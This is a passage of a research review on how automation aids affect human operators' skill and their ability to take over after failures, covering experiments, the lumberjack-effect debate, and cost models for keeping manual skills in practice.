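Novices have the most to gain from a correct example, because a person who already performs better than the advice has little to learn from it. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, gave an aid that was right 75% of the time to some of their 31 students and 30 certified screeners. Students with the aid detected guns and knives better than students without it, but the screeners got no such benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a field experiment with support agents at the online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings, but fell for those who had started with the highest, whose customers also became more likely to come back with the same problem. Both studies measured performance with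 the aid available, and *Generative AI in Action* leaves long-term learning and loss of skill to future work.

The argument also suits perceptual tasks, because an aid that circles a knife shows the learner most of what they need. Correct answers teach less when the skill is reasoning. A plant operator who reads that a valve has stuck learns the diagnosis, but not how to reach it from the gauges. A textbook example would include the steps to the diagnosis, but many automated aids leave them out.

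Even among perceptual tasks, the effect of automation on learning depends heavily on whether people can learn where to look. Luggage is packed haphazardly, so screeners have few patterns to guide their eyes. Anatomy is more regular, and McCarley and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than interns to look at the abnormal parts of a mammogram. A trainee radiologist who always follows a cue might therefore miss search practice that a luggage screener can do without.

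Quick feedback makes errors in the advice less harmful. A support agent soon sees whether a suggested reply has annoyed the customer, while a plant operator may wait hours to learn whether a diagnosis was right. How the learner uses the advice may also matter. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, compares the support agents with school pupils who did worse in an exam after practising with a chatbot that could supply answers. He suggests that revising a reply and seeing the reaction may build skill, while copying a finished solution replaces the practice. Neither study compared these ways of using advice in a randomised test, so this remains a hypothesis.

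Finally, an accurate aid provides examples only of the cases it gets right. An operator who has followed 1,000 cases with a 99% reliable aid has seen about 990 correct answers. If the aid then goes out of service, most faults will resemble ones the operator has seen solved. But those examples may be of little use when the aid is running and misdiagnoses an unusual fault, because it has never given a correct answer for that kind of fault.

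## The case that the operator's share of the work matters more than the error rate

Many aids take over only part of a case, although the practice and teaching arguments both assume that either the machine or the operator handles all of it. For example, an aid may diagnose stuck valves but leave the repairs to the operator, who then repairs valves every week whether the diagnoses are right 90% or 99% of the time. If people learn and keep only the parts of a task that they still perform, which parts the machine performs should matter more than how often it fails. Who starts the automation may also matter, because an operator who decides when to switch it on has to keep following the process.

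The plant with 1,000 cases a year illustrates how the degree of automation and its reliability combine. Suppose every case needs a diagnosis and a repair, and the operator does by hand whatever the aid leaves undone or gets wrong.

| What the aid does | Reliability | Diagnoses by hand | Repairs by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Diagnoses | 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Diagnoses and repairs | 90% | 100 | 100 |
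| Diagnoses and repairs | 99% | 10 | 10 |

Reliability affects how much practice operators get, but only in the parts of the job that the machine does. Automating the repair cuts repair practice tenfold if the machine is 90% reliable and a hundredfold if it is 99% reliable. Under the power law used earlier, a hundredfold cut makes the operator's last repair of the year take about four times as long. The degree of automation therefore matters more as machines become more reliable.

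This count leaves out checking. An operator who reads the gauges before accepting a diagnosis gets some practice at diagnosis even when the aid is right.

To show that the operator's share of the work matters more than the error rate, an experiment would have to vary both and then test people without the aid. Liechty varied both, but measured detection with the aid on. Most of the experiments below varied only how much the machine did, so they can show that the degree of automation affects what people can do alone, but not that it matters more than reliability.

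### Training with part of the job automated

Clegg, Heggestad and Blalock (2010), in *The Influences of Automation and Trainee Aptitude on Training Effectiveness*, taught people to run a simulated pasteurising plant. One group controlled the plant by hand, a second could start the automation themselves, and a third had automation that started automatically. Automation helped people early in training but hindered them later. When the experimenters removed it, only the third group did worse.

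This result fits the idea that people learn more when they decide when to use help. But people who control the switch may also leave the automation off more often, and so practice more by hand. An experimenter could separate these explanations by pairing each person who controls the switch with someone whose automation comes on at exactly the same times but who can't control it. Being able to call for help doesn't always benefit learners, though. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes how chess learners could practice less and gain less skill when they were given help on request as well as tips at key moments.

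Clegg and colleagues also found that automation weakened the link between trainees' general intelligence and their performance during training. A supervisor watching trainees work with the automation on would therefore be less able to tell which of them could learn to run the plant alone. The finding covers only performance during training, so it does not show that automation made the trainees' eventual skill more equal.

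A follow-up experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people simply learn the parts they perform. *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012) describes how Clegg and Heggestad tried to prevent the drop in trainees' performance in two ways. They gradually reduced the automation during training, and they randomly switched individual controls between the machine and the trainee. Both methods gave people practice at more of the job, but neither worked. Trainees may need to practise all the controls together, because a change in one affects how they should set the others.

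Blitch studied the question in flying, in a master's thesis that Clegg supervised. Twenty students trained on a simulator of the Predator, a military drone, in four sessions of about an hour each, usually on consecutive days. In the first session, everyone slowed the aircraft by hand while keeping it level. In the second, they practised a 180-degree turn 20 times. Half flew the whole turn themselves, while the other half only had to bank the aircraft because an autopilot handled the throttle and nose angle. In the third, everyone flew a straight descent by hand. In the fourth, they attempted a landing five times, which none had practised.

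Students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct angle of descent, with an average error of 186 on the simulator's scale, compared with 124 for the others. The autopilot had handled the throttle and nose angle, which control the descent, so these students did worse on the part of flying it had done for them. They had been free to concentrate on banking during the turns, but they followed the ground route to the runway no better than the other group.

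The experiment provides only weak evidence that the autopilot caused the difference. Blitch compared three measures of landing, and the result for the descent would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. By the fifth landing the gap had shrunk to 132 against 111, which was not significant. The groups may also have differed from the start. In the first session, before anyone had an autopilot, the students who later received one met the simulator's standard on an average of 1.3 of their 20 trials, compared with 5.7 in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students the test could easily miss a real difference in ability.

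*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training students on an inspection task, using an AI that was always right. The students checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had a defect, and completed the assembly of the good ones. One group trained without AI. In the second group, the AI made every decision and the student carried it out. In the third, the AI suggested a decision that the student could accept or reject. Everyone then inspected another 30 snowshoes without AI, with the same kinds of defect in a different order.

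Students who trained with the fully automated system made more mistakes on this test than those who made the final decision themselves. They also did worse than students who trained without AI, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students who worked with suggestions did about as well as those who trained without AI.

The fully automated system gave students 30 correct verdicts, which are 30 worked examples under the teaching argument. Yet students learned less from these verdicts than from making decisions. They had little reason to study the snowshoes once they had the machine's verdict, so they may have given the examples little attention. Goh's luggage screeners learned more with an aid than alone, but they still had to search the image and judge what they saw.

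However, the experiment changed reliability along with the degree of automation. The suggesting AI missed one of the six defects, so Passalacqua and colleagues describe it as 83% reliable, although it was right on 29 of all 30 cases (97%). Its errors were rare, but the researchers told students about its error rate in advance, and knowing that it could miss a defect may have made them inspect more carefully. A fourth group, with suggestions that were always right, would have shown whether this mattered.

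The comparison of skill also rests on fewer people than the total of 100 suggests. The training groups were part of a larger experiment with nine conditions, and the reported statistic, F(2, 27), implies that only about 33 people, or about 11 per training group, contributed to the test without AI.

Motivation could explain part of the result. Students who made the final decision reported more autonomy and found the task more meaningful than students whose AI decided for them. They may have learned more because they practised making the decision, because they cared more about the task, or both.

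### Taking over from different aids

Manzey and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping reliability the same while varying how much the aid did. All three aids diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, but they differed in whether they also listed the necessary actions or carried them out. Students did not get worse at diagnosing faults by hand after working with any of the aids, and they became faster at it.

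The only sign of lost skill was in keeping the system stable during a fault. Each repair took 60 seconds, during which students with the two simpler aids had to keep the oxygen level within its safe range by hand. The most automated aid did this for its users, so they missed roughly 18 minutes of manual practice over three blocks with six correctly handled faults each. When all the aids were removed, students who had used the simpler ones controlled the oxygen better than they had at the beginning, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse.

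Manzey and colleagues call these signs of an effect "weak". The difference became significant when they combined the two groups with simpler aids and compared them with the third. Still, the loss appeared in manual control, which only one group had stopped practising. This is the pattern we would expect if the operator's share of the work matters.

Students showed no loss in diagnosis, although all three aids took it over and the same reasoning might suggest a loss there too. This is probably because they checked the aid's diagnoses. The experimenters had warned them that the aid could be wrong, and they looked at an average of 93.5% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, so they were still doing much of the work of diagnosis. However, they did not necessarily think about the readings they looked at. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at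 every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

Automating one part of the job also changed how students did another part. Students with the most automated aid identified a fault in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Some complex faults could be confirmed only by adjusting the system and watching its response, and students with the most automated aid often skipped those adjustments. They had stopped operating the controls after a diagnosis, and they also seem to have become less willing to use them beforehand. Leaving diagnosis to operators may therefore not preserve their skill at it if the machine does everything afterwards.

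Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had earlier found a different result on essentially the same task. Their most automated aid diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People who had used this aid took over better after a complete failure than people whose aid only recommended actions. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups worked under different time pressure and that practice strongly affected everyone, so the degree of automation may not explain the result.

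The two aids also started the repair in different ways. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid waited for confirmation, so students who confirmed quickly finished sooner. In the earlier study, the aid started the repair automatically after an interval, so a quick decision saved no time and the operator could use the interval to check. The automatic start may have encouraged more checking there, whereas automatic starts in the pasteurising experiment were followed by a disadvantage later. What the operator does while the machine works may therefore matter more than who starts it.

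The literature is inconsistent about what Lorenz and colleagues found. Elsewhere in the same paper, Manzey and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their own result that less automation makes it easier to take over. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues scores one 2002 paper by Lorenz and colleagues as showing a modest disadvantage of higher automation at takeover, and another from the same year as showing an equally modest advantage. This work is not firm evidence that doing less of a task makes people better at taking it over.

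*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared two aids in simulated air traffic control, with 102 students assigned to each. Students had to keep aircraft from coming too close to one another. The less automated aid highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude whose paths converged. Students still had to judge which pairs would come too close and move one of the aircraft. The more automated aid found these conflicts and moved an aircraft itself. Both aids handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, so both were 80% reliable.

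The two aids were equally reliable, but they left the students with very different amounts of work. Students with the highlighting aid had to resolve all 30 conflicts and judge 18 other pairs that would pass close to each other safely. Students with the more automated aid had to resolve only the six conflicts that it missed. They took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with those six, although the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved in time.

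The difference in speed may have little to do with skill. Students with the more automated aid trusted it more, and may have watched the aircraft less closely when it missed a conflict. Students with the highlighting aid also intervened more often when two aircraft were not in conflict, so they may have been more willing to intervene. Testing both groups with the automation off might have shown whether one had become better at judging conflicts, but Griffiths and colleagues did not test either group this way.

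### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Researchers call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves results while it works, but makes them worse when it fails. The 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Nine of the experiments measured how well people performed when they had to take over. For each, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. The resulting score runs from −1, where more automation always went with worse performance, to +1, where it always went with better performance. The average score for takeover performance was −0.34, and five of the nine scores were negative. For performance while the automation was working, the average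 across 16 experiments was +0.51.

These averages describe the direction of the effect but not its size. The meta-analysis treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment could score zero even if automation had a real effect. Significant differences of two seconds and two minutes would count the same.

The meta-analysis found the sharpest loss in moving from aids that help people understand a situation to aids that choose or carry out the response. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the average score for takeover was −0.90. This is limited evidence that designers should leave the choice of action to the operator, because only two of the six experiments measured takeover, and both were by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. In one of the two, the life-support experiment, the loss appeared only when the aid carried out the actions.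 An aid that chose the actions but only listed them for the operator had no such effect.

It is also unclear whether the pattern holds in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Only one of those four measured takeover. It tested working air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect. Another tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise and found that performance was worse with more automation, even while the automation was working.

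Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can place complex equipment on a single scale from less to more automation. They cite a report by the US aviation regulator that several airlines gave up policies based on such a scale, because pilots can switch on parts of an autopilot system in different combinations. The operator's share of the work is therefore hard to express as one number outside a laboratory. Researchers can still ask which tasks the pilot continues to perform, and that question is better suited to studying skill.

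Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full control-room simulator. A computerised system helped the crews follow operating procedures, with automation ranging from none to high. More automation did not reduce task performance, and operators' awareness of the situation improved. They published the full results in 2019 and concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

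In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, all supporters of the lumberjack effect, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this had not been a proper test. Two of the four had also worked on the life-support experiment. They note that the procedure system never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close, and the system was still available to help the crew deal with it. More help with a fault might well improve the response to it. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the procedure system off or make it give wrong instructions.

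The reply also questions the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition and did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance when the automation works and performance when it fails. Operators did rate themselves as more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

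The objection about the procedure system is convincing, because people's performance with a working aid doesn't show how they would cope without it. But evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open there. The licensed operators had also learned their jobs before the experiment began. Even if automation never harmed their performance in a simulator session, new operators who trained with the same system for years might still fail to learn the procedures.

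### Why a poor takeover is not the same as lost skill

Much of this research aims to help designers decide how much to automate, and designers worry most about what happens just after a failure. A single session is enough to test how well operators take over at that point, whereas testing whether their skills last takes weeks or months.

The usual explanation for the lumberjack effect is that operators take over poorly mainly because they have lost situation awareness, meaning they don't know what state the system is in. Forgetting plays little part in this explanation either. A takeover involves noticing the failure, working out the current state and carrying out the response, and only the last depends mainly on manual control skill. The 12-second delay in the air traffic study could have arisen entirely before students noticed the problem.

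An experimenter could separate skill from awareness by stopping the simulation and briefing operators fully on the system's state before asking them to take over. Any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to skill. The last block of the life-support experiment came fairly close to this. It began after a break, students had no aid to rely on, and an alarm announced every fault. The small loss in manual control in that block is therefore better evidence about skill than the slower responses in the air traffic study, even though that study was much larger.

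Even so, the result may not hold months later. Students with the simpler aids had last controlled the oxygen by hand a few minutes before the final block, while those with the most automated aid had not done so for about two hours. Some of the advantage of the simpler aids could have come from recent practice, and that benefit fades.

The equation from Anderson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that d is 0.6, that all the practice in a block happens halfway through it, and that the previous day's practice doesn't count. At the start of the last block, students with the simpler aids would have about seven times the memory strength of students with the most automated aid. After a month without practice, the ratio would fall to about four, because all the practices would be almost equally old and only their number would matter. Including the previous day's training, which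 all the students shared, would shrink the difference further. An immediate test may therefore exaggerate the lasting harm from a short period with automation. Years of work with the same aid would be different, because the gap in the number of practices would keep growing.

The training experiments tested people without automation, but did so soon after the training. Students inspected snowshoes alone in the same session as their training. Blitch tested landing about two days after the autopilot session, with a session of manual flying in between. Passalacqua and colleagues recommend a study that follows people over time to test whether they retain the skill.

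## The case for letting some manual skills go

Even if automation erodes some of operators' skills, those skills may not be worth preserving. Practice takes time and money, and the ability to take over manually becomes less valuable as automation fails less often. An employer could reasonably weigh the loss of skill alongside other expenses and accept it when keeping operators in practice would cost more.

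The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, argues that most losses of skill are benign in the long run. Model T owners had to patch tire tubes and set the ignition timing by ear, which drivers of today's more reliable cars rarely need to do. Appiah also notes that after doctors had worked with an AI aid for colonoscopy, their polyp detection rate without it fell by six percentage points, but pooled data from 24,000 patients suggest that such aids raise detection by about 20%.

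Those two figures are on different scales. Singh and colleagues report that the doctors' unaided detection rate started at 28.4%, so a 20% improvement would add about 5.7 points, roughly as much as the doctors lost. If both figures applied to the same doctors, the aid would raise detection overall as long as it was available for slightly more than half of their procedures. But the gain and the loss come from different studies, and neither figure shows how the effect depends on the aid's reliability.

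### Fewer failures, handled worse

Suppose a plant has 1,000 cases a year and its operators try to rescue the ones that the machine gets wrong. The number of failures that nobody rescues is

cases × (1 − reliability) × (1 − share rescued)

The shares rescued in this table are invented.

| Reliability | Failures | Share rescued | Failures not rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
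| 99% | 10 | 30% | 7 |

With the 99% machine, the plant has about a third as many unrescued failures a year as with the 90% machine, even though each failure is 3.5 times as likely to go unrescued. The 95% machine leads to more unrescued failures than the 90% machine, because it halves the number of failures but triples the share that goes unrescued, from 20% to 60%. A plant that improves its automation gradually could therefore have more unrescued failures at first, before it has fewer.

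At 95% reliability, operators would have to rescue 60% of failures to keep unrescued failures at the original 20 a year. Above 98%, the machine fails fewer than 20 times a year, so the plant has fewer unrescued failures than before even if operators rescue none.

The count gives every unrescued failure equal weight, but the harder cases that Bainbridge expected automation to leave to operators may also do more damage. If each unrescued failure at 99% reliability did three times as much damage as one at 90%, the more reliable machine would have no advantage.

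### When practice pays for itself

A plant with fewer unrescued failures might still save money by keeping its operators in practice. Researchers have used expected value to make a related choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It takes into account how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions are worth, and how common failures are. Similar reasoning gives a rule for practice, which pays for itself if

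cases × failure rate × gain in rescue rate × loss per failure > cost of practice

Suppose that practice costs $50,000 a year and raises the share of failures that operators rescue by 30 percentage points, and that each unrescued failure costs $100,000. With 1,000 cases a year, practice breaks even when the machine fails once in 600 cases, a reliability of about 99.8%. If the machine is more reliable than that, practice costs more than it saves. If each unrescued failure costs much more, the break-even reliability is much closer to 100%.

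| Loss per failure | Break-even failure rate | Break-even reliability | Time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 600 | 99.83% | 7 months |
| $1 million | 1 in 6,000 | 99.983% | 6 years |
| $10 million | 1 in 60,000 | 99.9983% | 60 years |

The gain of 0.3 would probably vary with reliability. Operators whose machine rarely fails get little practice from failures, so planned practice may help them more. But the gain cannot exceed 1, which would mean that practice took operators from rescuing no failures to rescuing all of them. Even then, if each failure costs $100,000, practice would stop paying for itself at a reliability of 99.95%.

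The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the plant's owner bears 30% of the damage and its neighbours bear the rest, practice stops saving the owner money at about 99.4% reliability. Between 99.4% and 99.8%, the owner would save money by dropping practice, even though it is still worth its cost once the neighbours' losses are included.

### When workers can take their skill elsewhere

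The break-even rule takes the benefit of practice as given, whereas Singh and colleagues model how skill changes over two periods. In their model, an AI does a task better than the worker, but sometimes it is unavailable and the worker must do the task alone. The firm chooses how much to involve the worker in the task. More involvement lowers output now, because the worker is less able than the AI, but leaves the worker more skilled in the next period. More skilled workers also earn higher wages.

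A worker's skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Suppose a worker's current skill is s = 0.4 and the AI's capability is α = 0.8, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Bauer's formula, π is the failure rate, and φ and γ are the speeds of learning and erosion, set here to 0.5 and 0.3. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, full involvement (h = 1) raises the worker's skill to 0.418, while no involvement (h = 0) lowers it to 0.292. If the AI fails in 1% of cases, the results are 0.402 and 0.281. With a very reliable AI, involvement prevents loss but builds almost no new skill.

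If workers cannot leave, the firm involves them in the work only so that someone capable is available when the AI fails. It sets a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most involvement, because they gain the most from it and the extra skill adds least to their wages. The firm lets the skills of workers who are already well above the target decline.

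The target falls as the firm expects future AI to be more reliable. With the values Singh and colleagues use for one figure, the firm stops investing in anyone's skill once it expects the AI to be more than about 90% reliable in the second period. This is far below the 99.8% threshold in the earlier example, partly because a failure in this model costs no more than the revenue from the task. The result is therefore a poor guide for a chemical plant, where a failure can injure people.

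In a second version of the model, two firms compete for workers and pay the same market wages, so workers prefer the firm where they will learn more. This gives each firm a reason to attract workers by involving them. It favours the most skilled of those still below the AI's level, because extra skill raises their future wages most and involving them reduces output least.

Greater reliability can then either raise or lower involvement. In one example, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Singh and colleagues find that this peak weakens or disappears if people learn only from failures or only from the working AI, so the shape of the curve depends on whether the practice argument, the teaching argument, or both are right.

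Workers who change jobs take their skills with them, so one firm can benefit from another's training. In another example, a firm that fully involves its workers earns 7.465 per worker on the model's scale, while a rival that doesn't involve its workers at all earns 7.732. The example assumes an AI that fails in 72% of cases in the first period and 48% in the second, so it is weak evidence about highly reliable automation. But it gives a reason to be cautious when a firm stops practice, because the skill may still be worth its cost and the firm may simply expect to hire people who learned it elsewhere.

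The model is least convincing for experts. Singh and colleagues assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they use it, and that workers just below the AI's level lose very little. The model therefore doesn't account for veteran pilots whose skills decline from lack of practice.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* presents a model in which human skill is useful even while the automation works. An organisation looks for errors using evidence from both its staff and an automated checker. Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already plenty, so a better checker reduces the benefit of human skill, and the organisation spends less on maintaining it. In the model by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, a firm whose workers can't leave keeps the same skill target when future AI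 performs better but fails just as often, because the skill of workers who are less capable than the AI matters only when the AI fails.

The paper illustrates this with a simulation. The organisation loses 15% of its skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is out of service 20% of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The organisation knows all this, bears the full harm from missed errors, and minimises that harm plus the cost of maintaining skill. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long stretch without one, with false alarms held at 5%.

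| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker | At start of outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Over many periods, including outages, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker. During outages alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Better automation reduces total harm but makes each outage worse, and here the organisation chose this result deliberately. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm would let its skill fall much further. With the intermediate checker, it would detect 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%.

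A minimum skill standard would remove the worst of the weakness and raise the model's cost only modestly. If the organisation always had to keep enough skill to detect at least half of errors without its checker, its cost with the most informative checker would rise from 0.701 to about 0.807 per period on the model's scale. That is still well below the 1.203 with the intermediate checker. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during an outage. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would raise detection at the start of the outage from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

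The three checkers differ in how well they detect errors while running, but all are out of service equally often, so the simulation concerns the automation's accuracy, not the frequency of outages. Its parameters are illustrative, and the rapid recovery depends on training that takes effect within one period.

### Failures that arrive together

The break-even rule uses averages, so it treats ten failures spread over a year the same as ten failures on one day. But a skilled operator who can handle one failure a day might recover from all ten if they are spread out, and from only one if they happen on the same day.

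Systems from different companies can also fail at the same time. In *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, Lyon (2026) reported that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all appeared to be down on the same day in September 2026. The outages may have had separate causes, but a firm using one of these systems as a backup for another could have lost both.

A second AI may also make the same mistakes as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Errors this correlated would make a second AI a much weaker backup. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, that share rises to 8.2%.

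The forecasting result probably overstates the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree more than expected because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The forecasting study also measured error in a way that adds to the apparent agreement. It subtracted the outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who independently gave about 50% on every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors. But for an operator who needs a backup, the reason for shared errors matters less than whether the backup works. A case that is hard for both AIs still needs someone else to solve it, and it may be hard for people too.

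An outage can also coincide with an unusual number of errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of a system change that both disables the checker and introduces errors. An organisation that assumes errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working would then keep too little skill in reserve.

People who favour letting skills go can reply that correlated failures justify keeping a reserve of skilled people rather than having everyone practise. Appiah accepts that some rarely needed skills are worth keeping, but argues that they often need to exist only somewhere in the system. A few sailors who can navigate by the stars might be enough to guide a fleet if satellite navigation fails. The size of the reserve depends on how many failures could happen at once. If every ship loses its satellite signal, a navigator on one ship can do little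 for ships in another ocean. A firm that can suspend the work until the automation returns may need no human reserve at all.

### Reliability in new conditions

To apply the break-even rule, a plant has to know how often its machine fails, but rare failures are hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, a run of n cases without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A plant with 1,000 cases a year would need 1,800 cases without a failure, or nearly two years of records, to show that its machine fails less than once in 600 cases. For the $10 million loss, it would have to show a rate below one in 60,000, which would take 180,000 cases without a failure, or 180 years of records.

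Plants with the same machine can pool their records, and 180 similar plants could collect that many cases in a year. But past records are a poor guide when the equipment or the work changes, and those changes may cause the next failure.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that a minimum standard avoids part of this problem, because an organisation can require a certain level of unaided detection without estimating how likely an outage is. The organisation can also test the checker regularly on new cases from current work, which may reveal a decline before anyone declares an outage. It has to test its staff on unfamiliar cases too. If the checker fails because the work has changed, people who can handle only last year's cases won't be an adequate reserve.

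### Skills that are slow to rebuild

Dropping a skill is less risky if people can relearn it before they need it. The same paper gives a calculation for cases where they can't. If an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to help, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. If it starts with exactly 1, it will have only 0.729 in the last period before help arrives. Training already under way reduces the starting level required, and so does any skill people regain by doing the work during the outage.

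The US Navy let a backup skill lapse and later had to rebuild it. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to find a ship's position from the stars. It ended the remaining lessons in 2006, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). Lessons resumed in 2015, partly because officials feared cyber attacks on electronic navigation. Arneson notes that ordinary causes, such as an electrical failure on board, were more likely than cyber attacks to make GPS unusable.

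The Naval Academy's return to celestial navigation gives some support to both sides. GPS had never been shut off, according to a government website cited in AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. It located a ship to within feet, while a skilled celestial navigator might get within 1.5 miles, so the Navy had good reason to think it would rarely need the older skill. But the new classroom instruction lasted only three hours, too little to make students skilled with a sextant, although some also practiced on summer cruises.

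Finding teachers was also difficult. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had set up a foundation in the early 1980s partly to stay in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002, and Carraway told AP that the old navigators had all died. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, shared its materials with the Naval Academy.

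A profession can also run short of future teachers while its current experts do well. In Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies how people learn skills at work, says that AI makes senior programmers more productive but can deprive juniors of the chance to learn by working with them. Employers may not notice the loss until the seniors retire.

The break-even rule compares costs only at today's reliability, so it is too favourable to dropping practice when skills are slow to rebuild. At the plant that loses $100,000 per failure and has a machine that is 99.9% reliable, practice costs $50,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of losses, so stopping it saves $20,000 a year. If a change in the work cuts reliability to 99%, practised operators would prevent $300,000 of losses a year, or $250,000 after subtracting the cost of practice. If rebuilding the skill takes five years, the plant forgoes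 a total of $1.25 million, which would take more than 60 years of savings to cover.

If the plant cuts the rebuilding time to one year by keeping a few people who can teach the skill, the loss falls to $250,000. The savings would then cover that loss in about 12 years, not counting the cost of keeping the teachers.

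## Do operators learn the task from automation failures, or only learn to check?

Suppose an aid reports a stuck valve to a plant operator when the real problem is a faulty sensor. An operator who catches the mistake can learn how a faulty sensor shows up on the gauges, which is part of the task. They can also learn that the aid is wrong more often than they thought, and when to check it, for example by comparing two flow readings whenever it reports a stuck valve.

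The practice argument depends on operators learning the task from failures, because knowledge of the aid is of little use once it is gone. If they mostly learn about the aid instead, an unreliable aid will make them warier but no better at finding faults alone.

An unaided test measures how well people have learned the task. To measure what they have learned about the aid, experimenters can ask people how often they expect it to be right, or record which readings they look at before accepting its advice. Most experiments on automation failures have measured checking, or whether people catch the aid's next mistake. Goh's luggage-screening experiment is an exception, because it compared two levels of reliability and then removed the aid.

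### Training with a system that fails half the time

In the most direct test of whether failures during training help people later, researchers trained 40 people for three hours to run a simulated industrial process. Some trained with a system that was 100% reliable and others with one that was 50% reliable. Everyone then took a 2.5-hour test, in which the system was 100% reliable for some and 60% reliable for others. Participants could choose among six degrees of automation. Most chose one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them, and they seldom changed it.

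The reliability of the system people trained with had little effect on their performance or complacency. If failures had taught them the task, those who trained with the 50% reliable system should have coped better with the 60% one. The system they were using at the time mattered more. Performance and self-confidence were lower with the 60% system, and people became complacent with the 100% one.

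This result is only weak evidence against the practice argument, because the automation was still available during the test. People who had learned from the failures how to find faults might have scored no higher than people who hadn't, if both relied mostly on the system. With only 20 people in each training condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit. A difference had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

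In a related experiment, researchers trained 45 people for 3.5 hours with an automatic repair system and tested them a week later, a longer delay than in most of this research. During training, the system always worked for some people, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for others, and missed faults altogether for the rest. In the test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with the system that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Their training had shown them that the system could miss faults, but it did little to prepare them for wrong diagnoses.

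The three groups trusted the system to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test. The system was again running throughout, so the experiment shows what people remembered about it after a week, but not how well they could have done the task without it.

### Misses and wrong diagnoses teach different lessons

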